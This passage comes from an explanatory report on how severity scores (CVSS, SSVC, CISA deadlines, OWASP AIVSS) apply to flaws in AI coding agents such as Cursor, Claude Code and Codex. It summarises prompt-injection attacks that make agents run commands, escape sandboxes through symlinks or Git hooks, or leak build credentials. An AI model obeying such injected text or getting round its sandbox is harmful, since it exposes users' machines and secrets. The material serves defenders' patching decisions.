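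Digital Matters found no CVE or vendor advisory when it checked in late September, so there was no official score to compare with AIR's label. A reader can estimate one under CVSS 3.1. If the attacker publishes their own plugin and the agent updates it automatically, it is defensible to rate User Interaction as None and Attack Complexity as Low. With High for all three kinds of damage and Scope unchanged, the score is 9.8.

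If the attacker must first take over someone else's repository, an analyst could rate Attack Complexity as High, which gives a score of 8.1. If the developer has to install the plugin during the attack, User Interaction is Required and the score is 8.8.

AIR called the flaw "high-severity", which fits both lower scores, although it could have argued for "critical". The claims about how many agents the flaw affected and how new it was are exaggerated, but the severity label is justified.

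#### How the vendors responded

The vendors' responses support AIR's technical finding. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. When Constantin wrote about the flaw on 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool describes a pinned plugin as immune to the kinds of change that Plugin4Shell allowed. That broken promise is a good reason to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability even without a CVE.

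The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* described flaws in these agents as an "immediate risk to businesses". Whether Plugin4Shell posed an immediate risk depended on which agent a business used and whether that agent was up to date. Claude Code's fix had been available for three months when AIR publicly disclosed the flaw, and AIR had verified Codex's fix on 12 August. Copilot users had no fix to install.

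### curl and the scores its maintainer rejected

The best-documented complaint about inflated ratings comes from outside AI. The curl project rated CVE-2023-27536 low severity when it published the flaw in March 2023, but NVD later scored it 9.8. *NVD Damage (continue)* (2023) quotes from Stenberg's email to NVD, in which he called the score "ridiculous" and asked who benefits from "scaremongering the world like this". NVD lowered the score to 7.5, which still counts as high, and Stenberg replied that the flaw wasn't high severity either.

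A similar dispute followed in December 2024. The curl team rated CVE-2024-11053 as low because it depended on an unusual set of circumstances. CISA scored it 9.1, and Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*, recalls learning of the score after news sites had reported it. Stenberg sent CISA a correction urging it to at least lower the score to 5.3. CISA changed its score to 3.4 within 90 minutes, without explaining why.

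A drop of 5.7 points in an afternoon is strong evidence that the original score was careless. The new score was even lower than Stenberg had requested and falls in the same band as curl's own rating. But neither CISA nor NVD had a bounty to collect or a product to sell. Stenberg blames a lack of time and knowledge, which explains the error better than a financial motive does. A small group of analysts has to score flaws in thousands of products they don't know well.

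Other businesses can profit from such an error without having caused it. Many security scanners raise an alert when a score passes a threshold, and Stenberg has heard from users whose contracts require them to deal with those alerts within a fixed number of days. The curl project then has to calm those users.

#### Why curl doesn't use CVSS

Curl's security team refuses to provide CVSS scores. It instead rates each flaw low, medium, high or critical, using its knowledge of the code and how people use it. Curl runs in more than 20 billion installations, and Stenberg argues that one number can't describe a flaw's effect on all of them. The team considered publishing a made-up score to stop CISA from adding its own, but decided that this would be close to lying.

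One reader of the post reasonably asked how the team could trust its own ratings when it has no control over how people use curl. A maintainer may know the code better than anyone and still miss an unusual installation where an otherwise minor flaw is serious. The team also had reasons to prefer low ratings, because severe flaws cost it more in bounties and brought more worried questions. CISA's correction suggests that curl's rating was right in the 2024 case. The 2023 dispute is less clear, because NVD still considered that flaw high after reexamining it.

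Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 because Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports, many of them written with AI. The decision suggests that money can affect how many reports people send. It isn't evidence that money raises the ratings of real flaws, because the problem was worthless reports rather than valid flaws with inflated scores.

### When a low rating suits the vendor

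A vendor can hide a flaw by fixing it without announcing the fix. Digital Matters read the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 and found nine entries, none of which mentioned the Plugin4Shell fix. A customer who decides when to update by reading those notes would have had no reason to hurry. With no CVE, scanners probably wouldn't have flagged the old version either.

But Anthropic had a good reason to keep quiet in June. Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI had the same flaw, and a clear description could have helped attackers target users of those tools. That reason became much weaker once AIR published everything in September. OpenAI was more open and listed a change in Codex 0.146.0 that verified the version of each pinned plugin.

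Vendors can also reject a report that later gets a CVE number. According to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*, Anthropic closed the reports of CVE-2026-35020 and CVE-2026-35022 as "Informative" and compared the behaviour to a Git feature that runs a helper program to supply passwords. Phoenix Security accepts the comparison but thinks it hurts Anthropic's case, because the Git feature has produced seven CVEs since 2020 and Git's developers added protections after each one. That is a strong reply if the flaws are as similar as Phoenix Security believes. Phoenix Security sells security products, but readers can check its argument against Git's public record.

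Bounty decisions are harder to interpret. Hyrax (2026) describes a flaw that Pillar Security found in the automated agents Google used to manage one of its open-source projects. An outsider could use an agent with few privileges to influence one with more, and expose a cloud credential. Google fixed the problem but decided that it didn't qualify for a reward. The decision saved Google money, but a bounty programme's scope rules may exclude a real flaw, so the refusal doesn't show how severe Google thought this one was.

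### Ratings that go against the rater's interest

Several cases don't fit the pattern that financial interest would produce, in which vendors score their own flaws low and security companies score them high.

| Flaw | Who rated it | What their interest would predict | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI in headless mode | Google, the vendor | Low | 10.0 |
| Cursor's symlink flaw | Cursor, the vendor | Low | 9.3 |
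| GhostApproval in Amazon Q | Wiz, a security company | High | High, the same band as Amazon's own 8.5 |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action | Tenable, a security company | High | Medium |
| curl, CVE-2024-11053 | CISA, a government agency | No clear direction | 9.1, then 3.4 |

Google and Cursor both had something to lose from a high rating, yet both put a critical score in an advisory about their own product. This is the best evidence that researchers did not invent the critical ratings. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* similarly reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google all rated GhostApproval high or critical.

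Despite these examples, vendors can still have an incentive to underrate flaws. Cursor first rejected the DuneSlide report that led to its 9.3 rating, and Google downgraded two findings in Antigravity. But by the time a vendor publishes an advisory, it usually has a fix, and a high score helps persuade people to install the fix. A vendor may therefore accept a high rating in public even after resisting the report in private.

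A rating that goes against the rater's interest can still be wrong. Cursor's 9.3 depends on treating a developer's ordinary request as no user interaction, and that choice is no less doubtful because the vendor made it.

Tenable (2026) rated a flaw medium, even though Tenable sells vulnerability scanners and might have gained from a more frightening label. Like Adversa AI, it found that a pull request could run commands through Claude Code's GitHub Action and reach the job's secrets, but Tenable reported that a user with special privileges had to trigger the action. The medium rating may even be too low. Under version 3.1, with interaction Required and Scope unchanged, the score is 6.5 if an analyst counts only the theft of secrets, but 8.8 if they count full control of the job.

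The five cases were chosen because they are informative, so they can't show how often interests affect ratings. A fair test would have analysts score the same flaws without knowing who had found them or what anyone had earned, then compare their scores with the published ones. Without such a test, a reader can only look for exaggeration in individual claims. AIR's "millions of agents" is an exaggeration because the attack's prerequisites contradict it, and would be even if AIR had nothing to sell. The largest error in the table, CISA's 9.1 for curl, came from an agency with no financial reason to make it.

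## Turning a rating into a patching decision

A company that runs Cursor has to decide whether to interrupt work to update today, wait for the next round of maintenance, or leave the old version alone for now. It can do this without settling whether CurXecute deserves 8.5 or 9.8. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the company sets the score aside and answers a few questions that lead to an action. The environmental metrics in CVSS instead let it recalculate the score for its own circumstances.

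### SSVC's questions and outcomes

SSVC has several versions because a vendor writing a patch and a company installing one make different decisions. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives an example for companies that install patches.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: what do attackers have? | None, a public proof of concept or well-known method, or active attacks |
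| Exposure: how easily can outsiders reach the system? | Small (a local program), controlled (some restrictions) or open (such as a web server) |
| Automatable: can an attacker reliably automate finding victims, preparing the attack, delivering it and triggering it? | Yes or no |
| Human impact: what happens to people and to the organisation's essential work? | Low, medium, high or very high |

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means acting during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, working overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means using all available resources for the fix, even if normal operations have to pause.

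Of the 72 possible combinations, 42 lead to "scheduled" and only three to "immediate". All three require active attacks and open exposure, so a flaw in an editor on a laptop would not normally reach "immediate", even with a CVSS score of 10.0.

CISA (2022) published its own decision tree for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It replaces exposure with technical impact, which is "total" if the attacker gains full control of the software and "partial" otherwise. It also considers the effect on essential services and public well-being. The outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. CISA's answers for CurXecute lead to Track or Track*, depending on how much essential work relies on the tool. For both outcomes, CISA recommends updating on the normal schedule.

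CISA's definition of technical impact takes into account how many attempts an attacker can make, which suits prompt injection better than anything in the CVSS base score. The impact is partial rather than total if the attacker has a small random chance of total control and can't reasonably make enough attempts to overcome the odds. Someone who can post a hundred messages in a public channel may need only one to work, so the impact is total. If the attacker gets one try before somebody notices, partial may be fairer.

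#### CISA's 2026 deadlines

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to set patching deadlines by four yes-or-no questions, none of which is about the CVSS score. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that CISA publishes three of the answers for every CVE: whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attack is automatable and whether its impact is total. The agency has to work out for itself whether the affected machine is publicly exposed. For a flaw with total impact that isn't in KEV, CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives these deadlines:

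| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade or rebuild |
| No | Yes | 60 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | 3 days |

According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, agencies had 180 days to start meeting the deadlines, which gave them until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. Other organisations can choose whether to follow them.

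### Rescoring a flaw for one setting

CVSS 3.1 has two kinds of environmental metric. Modified metrics replace any of the eight base values with one that fits the local setting. Security requirements record how much the organisation depends on the affected system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, as Low (0.5), Medium (1.0) or High (1.5). If Scope is unchanged, FIRST's formula becomes:

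```
MISS = the smaller of 0.915 and
       1 − (1 − CR × MC) × (1 − IR × MI) × (1 − AR × MA)

Environmental score = Roundup(6.42 × MISS + 8.22 × MAV × MAC × MPR × MUI)
```

An M before a metric marks its modified value, and CR, IR and AR are the confidentiality, integrity and availability requirements. MISS is the modified impact sub-score. If the team uses the multipliers for known exploits and available fixes, it applies them afterwards.

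The limit of 0.915 matters for coding tools because a flaw with High for all three kinds of damage already has an impact sub-score of 0.9148. Recording that a server is critical to the whole business therefore hardly changes the score. Setting the requirements to Low, because the affected machine is disposable and holds nothing of value, reduces MISS to 0.627 and the score by about 1.8 points.

A team that sets every disputed value itself gets the same result whether it starts from GitHub's vector or NVD's. The disagreement between the 8.5 and 9.8 scores affects the result only through disputed values the team leaves unchanged.

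### CurXecute in three settings

The example starts from NVD's 9.8 score for CurXecute. In all three settings, Cursor is older than version 1.3.9 and the project has no MCP settings file, which GCVE lists as a condition of the attack. The agent reads text containing the attacker's instruction. The calculations keep NVD's ratings of Low for Attack Complexity and High for all three kinds of damage, as well as its unchanged Scope. They leave out the multipliers for exploits and fixes.

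The in-house developer's agent reads only text written by colleagues. Few developers fit this exactly, because in-house projects usually include open-source packages with documentation written by strangers. The other developer regularly downloads unfamiliar projects and asks the agent about them. Both have ordinary laptops, and losing control of either laptop would disrupt the company's work but not stop an essential function.

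The build system runs the agent on every pull request, including those from strangers, and holds credentials that can change the company's live service. Cursor is mainly a desktop editor and is rarely run this way, but other coding agents often are. An attacker with those credentials could stop the service and cause its customers some harm.

| | In-house code only | Strangers' repositories | Unattended build system |
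|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Local | Local | Network |
| Privileges Required | Low (a colleague's account) | None | None |
| User Interaction | Required | Required | None |
| Security requirements | Medium for all three | Medium for all three | High for confidentiality and integrity, Medium for availability |
| **Environmental score** | **7.3** | **7.8** | **9.8** |
| Exploitation | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept |
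| Exposure | Small | Controlled | Open |
| Automatable | No | No | Yes |
| Human impact | Low | Low | High |
| **SSVC outcome** | **Defer** | **Defer** | **Out-of-cycle** |
| **CISA's 2026 deadline** | **Next major upgrade** | **Next major upgrade** | **14 days, or 3 if automatable** |

The two developers' scores differ by only half a point, although one encounters far more hostile material than the other, because CVSS has no metric for how often a developer encounters such material. Even that half point depends on counting a colleague's account as a privilege. A strict analyst would set Privileges Required to None and give both developers 7.8.

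The credentials on the build system don't raise its score because the impact is already rated at the maximum. The credentials could raise the score to 10.0 if the analyst treats the live service as a separate security authority and sets Scope to Changed. If the prompt injection is unreliable enough to make Attack Complexity High, the three scores fall to 6.7, 7.0 and 8.1.

#### How firm the SSVC outcomes are

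Several of the SSVC answers are debatable. CISA recorded "none" for exploitation of CurXecute, but that answer also requires that no proof of concept be public. Aim Labs had already described its attack, and a hidden instruction needs little or no special code, so "public proof of concept" seems closer.

"Controlled" is a compromise for the developer who opens strangers' projects. Cursor runs locally, which suggests "small", but CERT/CC uses "controlled" for flaws that attackers can reach by combining them with others in a few steps. An attacker targeting the in-house developer would first have to get into the company's code, and that extra step supports "small".

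For the developer who opens strangers' projects, raising any one of the four answers by one level changes "defer" to "scheduled". For the build system, lowering any one of them changes "out-of-cycle" to "scheduled". None of these changes would require a laptop user to stop work. SSVC therefore limits the consequences of arguments about CVSS, though it doesn't remove the arguments.

CERT/CC also lets teams assign different priorities to the same answers, depending on how much risk they accept. A company whose developers all hold production credentials might reasonably remove the "defer" outcome from its table.

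### Whether an attack is automatable

CISA classified CurXecute and the Git settings flaw described in GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) as not automatable. It classified the symlink flaw, CVE-2026-50549, as automatable, according to MITRE's copy of the record. In all three cases, an attacker can use prompt injection to run commands on the victim's machine.

| | CurXecute | CVE-2026-26268 (Git settings) | CVE-2026-50549 (symlink) |
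|---|---|---|---|
| The user's part, according to the record | No approval | No interaction | Only "a benign prompt" |
| GitHub's Attack Complexity | High | High | Low |
| GitHub's Privileges Required | Low | High | None |
| CISA: automatable? | No | No | Yes |

The descriptions don't explain why CISA's answers differ. If anything, the need for user action is clearest in the symlink record. The answers do match GitHub's vectors, since the only "yes" is for the flaw that GitHub rated as easy to exploit without privileges. CISA answered within 15 hours of publication each time, so its analysts may have relied on those vectors, but three cases are too few to establish that.

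CISA's guidance supports both "yes" and "no" on whether a remote code execution flaw in an editor on a laptop is automatable. Under its 2022 guide, a flaw that allows remote code execution without a login is probably automatable, but one effective barrier to an attack spreading by itself is enough for a "no". CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* also gives "yes" as the expected answer for remote code execution, but it lists a component that attackers can't search for on the network as a reason for "no", and an editor on a laptop is such a component.

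The four steps don't distinguish the flaws either, because the same obstacles apply to all three. Attackers can't scan the internet for laptops running an old version of Cursor. They can write one instruction for many victims and post it widely with a script, but a developer then has to point the agent at it and the model has to follow it. CurXecute also needs the settings file to be missing, and the Git attack needs a later Git operation, but both conditions are common.

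The different answers therefore don't seem justified. "No" is the better answer for all three when the tool runs on a laptop, because the attacker can't find the victims or make their agents read the text. "Yes" is better for a build system that processes anyone's submission, because the attacker can search public workflow files for targets and trigger each job. But CISA has to give one answer per CVE, and its guide tells analysts to consider how people usually deploy the product.

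Under the 2026 deadlines, an agency could leave CurXecute unpatched on a laptop until the next major upgrade but would have to fix the symlink flaw within 60 days. On a publicly exposed machine, it would have 14 days to fix CurXecute and three days to fix the symlink flaw.

The security company Securin criticises the federal deadlines, and SSVC in general, for judging each CVE separately even though attackers combine several. This is only partly fair, because CISA's guide lets analysts consider combined attacks when they decide whether a vulnerability is automatable. The criticism is stronger for coding tools, because the prompt injection that starts the attack usually has no CVE of its own.

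### Scoring systems made for AI

Some security researchers think CVSS can't describe agents properly and have proposed new scales. The most developed is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the software security non-profit OWASP. The current version, 0.8, dates from 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds points for what the agent can do. An analyst gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

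- autonomy, meaning whether it acts without a human's agreement
- the reach of its tools
- control through natural language
- use of its surroundings to make decisions
- unpredictable behaviour
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- memory between sessions
- changing identities or permissions
- work with other agents
- the ability to change itself or run code it has written

The formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

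```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if the flaw is under attack, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The default is 0.97, partly because a prompt injection is ordinary text that takes little work to turn into an attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

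#### What AIVSS does to coding-tool scores

CurXecute's score can't be used directly in the formula because OWASP rules out CVSS 3.1 scores, so the table uses three symlink flaws that have CVSS 4.0 scores. It applies the default threat multiplier and gives each tool the same factor total of 6.0. This total assumes full marks for tools, language, unpredictability and running its own code, half marks for autonomy, surroundings, traceability and memory, and zero for identity and other agents.

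| Flaw | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS, weak protection | AIVSS, partial | AIVSS, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Amazon Q, CVE-2026-12958 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-39861 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 6.1 |

With the default settings, AIVSS would rate all three flaws critical. It would do the same for any flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7.5 in an agent with this factor total. Ratings also rise across OWASP's ten worked examples, where the number rated critical goes from three to seven and one score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP assumes weak protection in all ten, so none shows a score falling.

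AIVSS is less useful for separating the three settings described earlier. For a flaw that starts at 9.3, the maximum score on all ten factors adds only 0.7 points, while partial protection subtracts more than 1.5, so the result depends mostly on one judgement about protection. A company can't count Cursor's sandbox as protection against the symlink flaw, because the flaw defeats it.

AIVSS adds points for tools and autonomy, which partly counts the same danger twice, because a high CVSS score for a coding tool already reflects its ability to run commands. Unpredictable behaviour also always raises the AIVSS score, even though it can make a prompt injection less reliable, which is a reason to lower the score under CVSS.

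The numbers are also provisional. OWASP describes the 0.67 as an initial value that its contributors agreed on, and warns users against averaging scores or treating 9.4 and 9.7 as different.

OWASP's advice is more useful than its scoring method. When most of the score comes from the agent's abilities, OWASP recommends limiting them through narrower tool access, shorter memory or more human oversight. That makes sense for prompt injection, which no patch removes completely. But OWASP is wrong to suggest that patching alone won't materially reduce the risk in these cases, because updating Cursor closes the symlink flaw however much autonomy the agent has. OWASP is also working on an SSVC approach for agents, which might suit patching decisions better.

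#### A scale for add-ons

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a severity score for the add-ons called skills. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on how easily someone could redirect its instructions (I), how sensitive its data are (D), how hard its actions are to undo (U), how far damage could spread (S) and how much it helps other skills cause harm (H). The score is (2I + 1.5D + 1.5U + 2S + 2H) ÷ 2.7.

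In Hossain and colleagues' example, a skill that deletes email on request scores 7.2, or high, although it has no bug and no hostile author. The scale therefore helps a team decide what to install, but it can't replace a severity rating for a flaw in Cursor. They sensibly publish their score next to the CVSS score instead of combining the two, because a gap between them is informative. They chose the weights by judgement, as OWASP did.

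### The cost of waiting and the cost of hurrying

A team can compare the expected loss from waiting with the cost of acting. Suppose a campaign has a 1 in 2,500 chance of succeeding against a particular developer, as in the earlier example, and a success costs the company $100,000. Waiting through one such campaign then costs an average of $40 per developer. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, a five-minute update costs about $8 and a lost working day costs $800. The company should therefore update promptly, but it shouldn't stop all work until the update is done.

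For the build system, by contrast, if there is a 1 in 50 chance of a $1 million loss, waiting costs an average of $20,000, so the company could justify stopping the system for a day. These figures are also assumptions, but the decision would be the same even if they were several times too high.

A company that treats every vulnerability rated 9.8 as an emergency wastes time on false alarms and has less left for urgent fixes. CyberScoop reports that when CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of its vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

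#### When the update is nearly free

SSVC priorities, including those from CISA's tree, don't depend on how easy a fix is to apply, so "Defer" is a poor reason to refuse an update that takes a minute. The argument over the score hardly matters for a developer whose coding tool updates itself. That developer could have been safe from CurXecute before NVD rated it critical.

Updates carry some risk too. CERT/CC recommends testing a patch first if the system's availability is critical or if a bad patch is hard to reverse. Neither usually applies to an editor on a laptop, but a broken agent on a build system could hold up every release. Automatic updates can also install malicious code, such as the altered versions of Amazon Q and Nx Console. Waiting a day to update would have avoided the short-lived Nx Console release, but not necessarily the Amazon Q one.

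The rating matters more when a company has pinned the tool's version in a build image, or when the vendor hasn't released a patch. The company then has to change how it uses the tool. Removing the deployment credentials from the example build system would reduce its human impact to low and change its SSVC outcome from "out-of-cycle" to "scheduled". Running the agent only on trusted contributors' work would also change the outcome to "scheduled", by reducing exposure. The developer who opens strangers' projects could use a disposable machine with no passwords or keys, which would lower the environmental score from 7.8 to 5.9.

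An update doesn't undo an earlier attack, and a stolen credential still works afterward. CISA's 2026 rules require a check for signs of compromise only for certain flaws in KEV, and KEV misses many attacks. A company that ran a vulnerable agent on strangers' pull requests should replace the deployment credentials unless its logs can rule out a theft.
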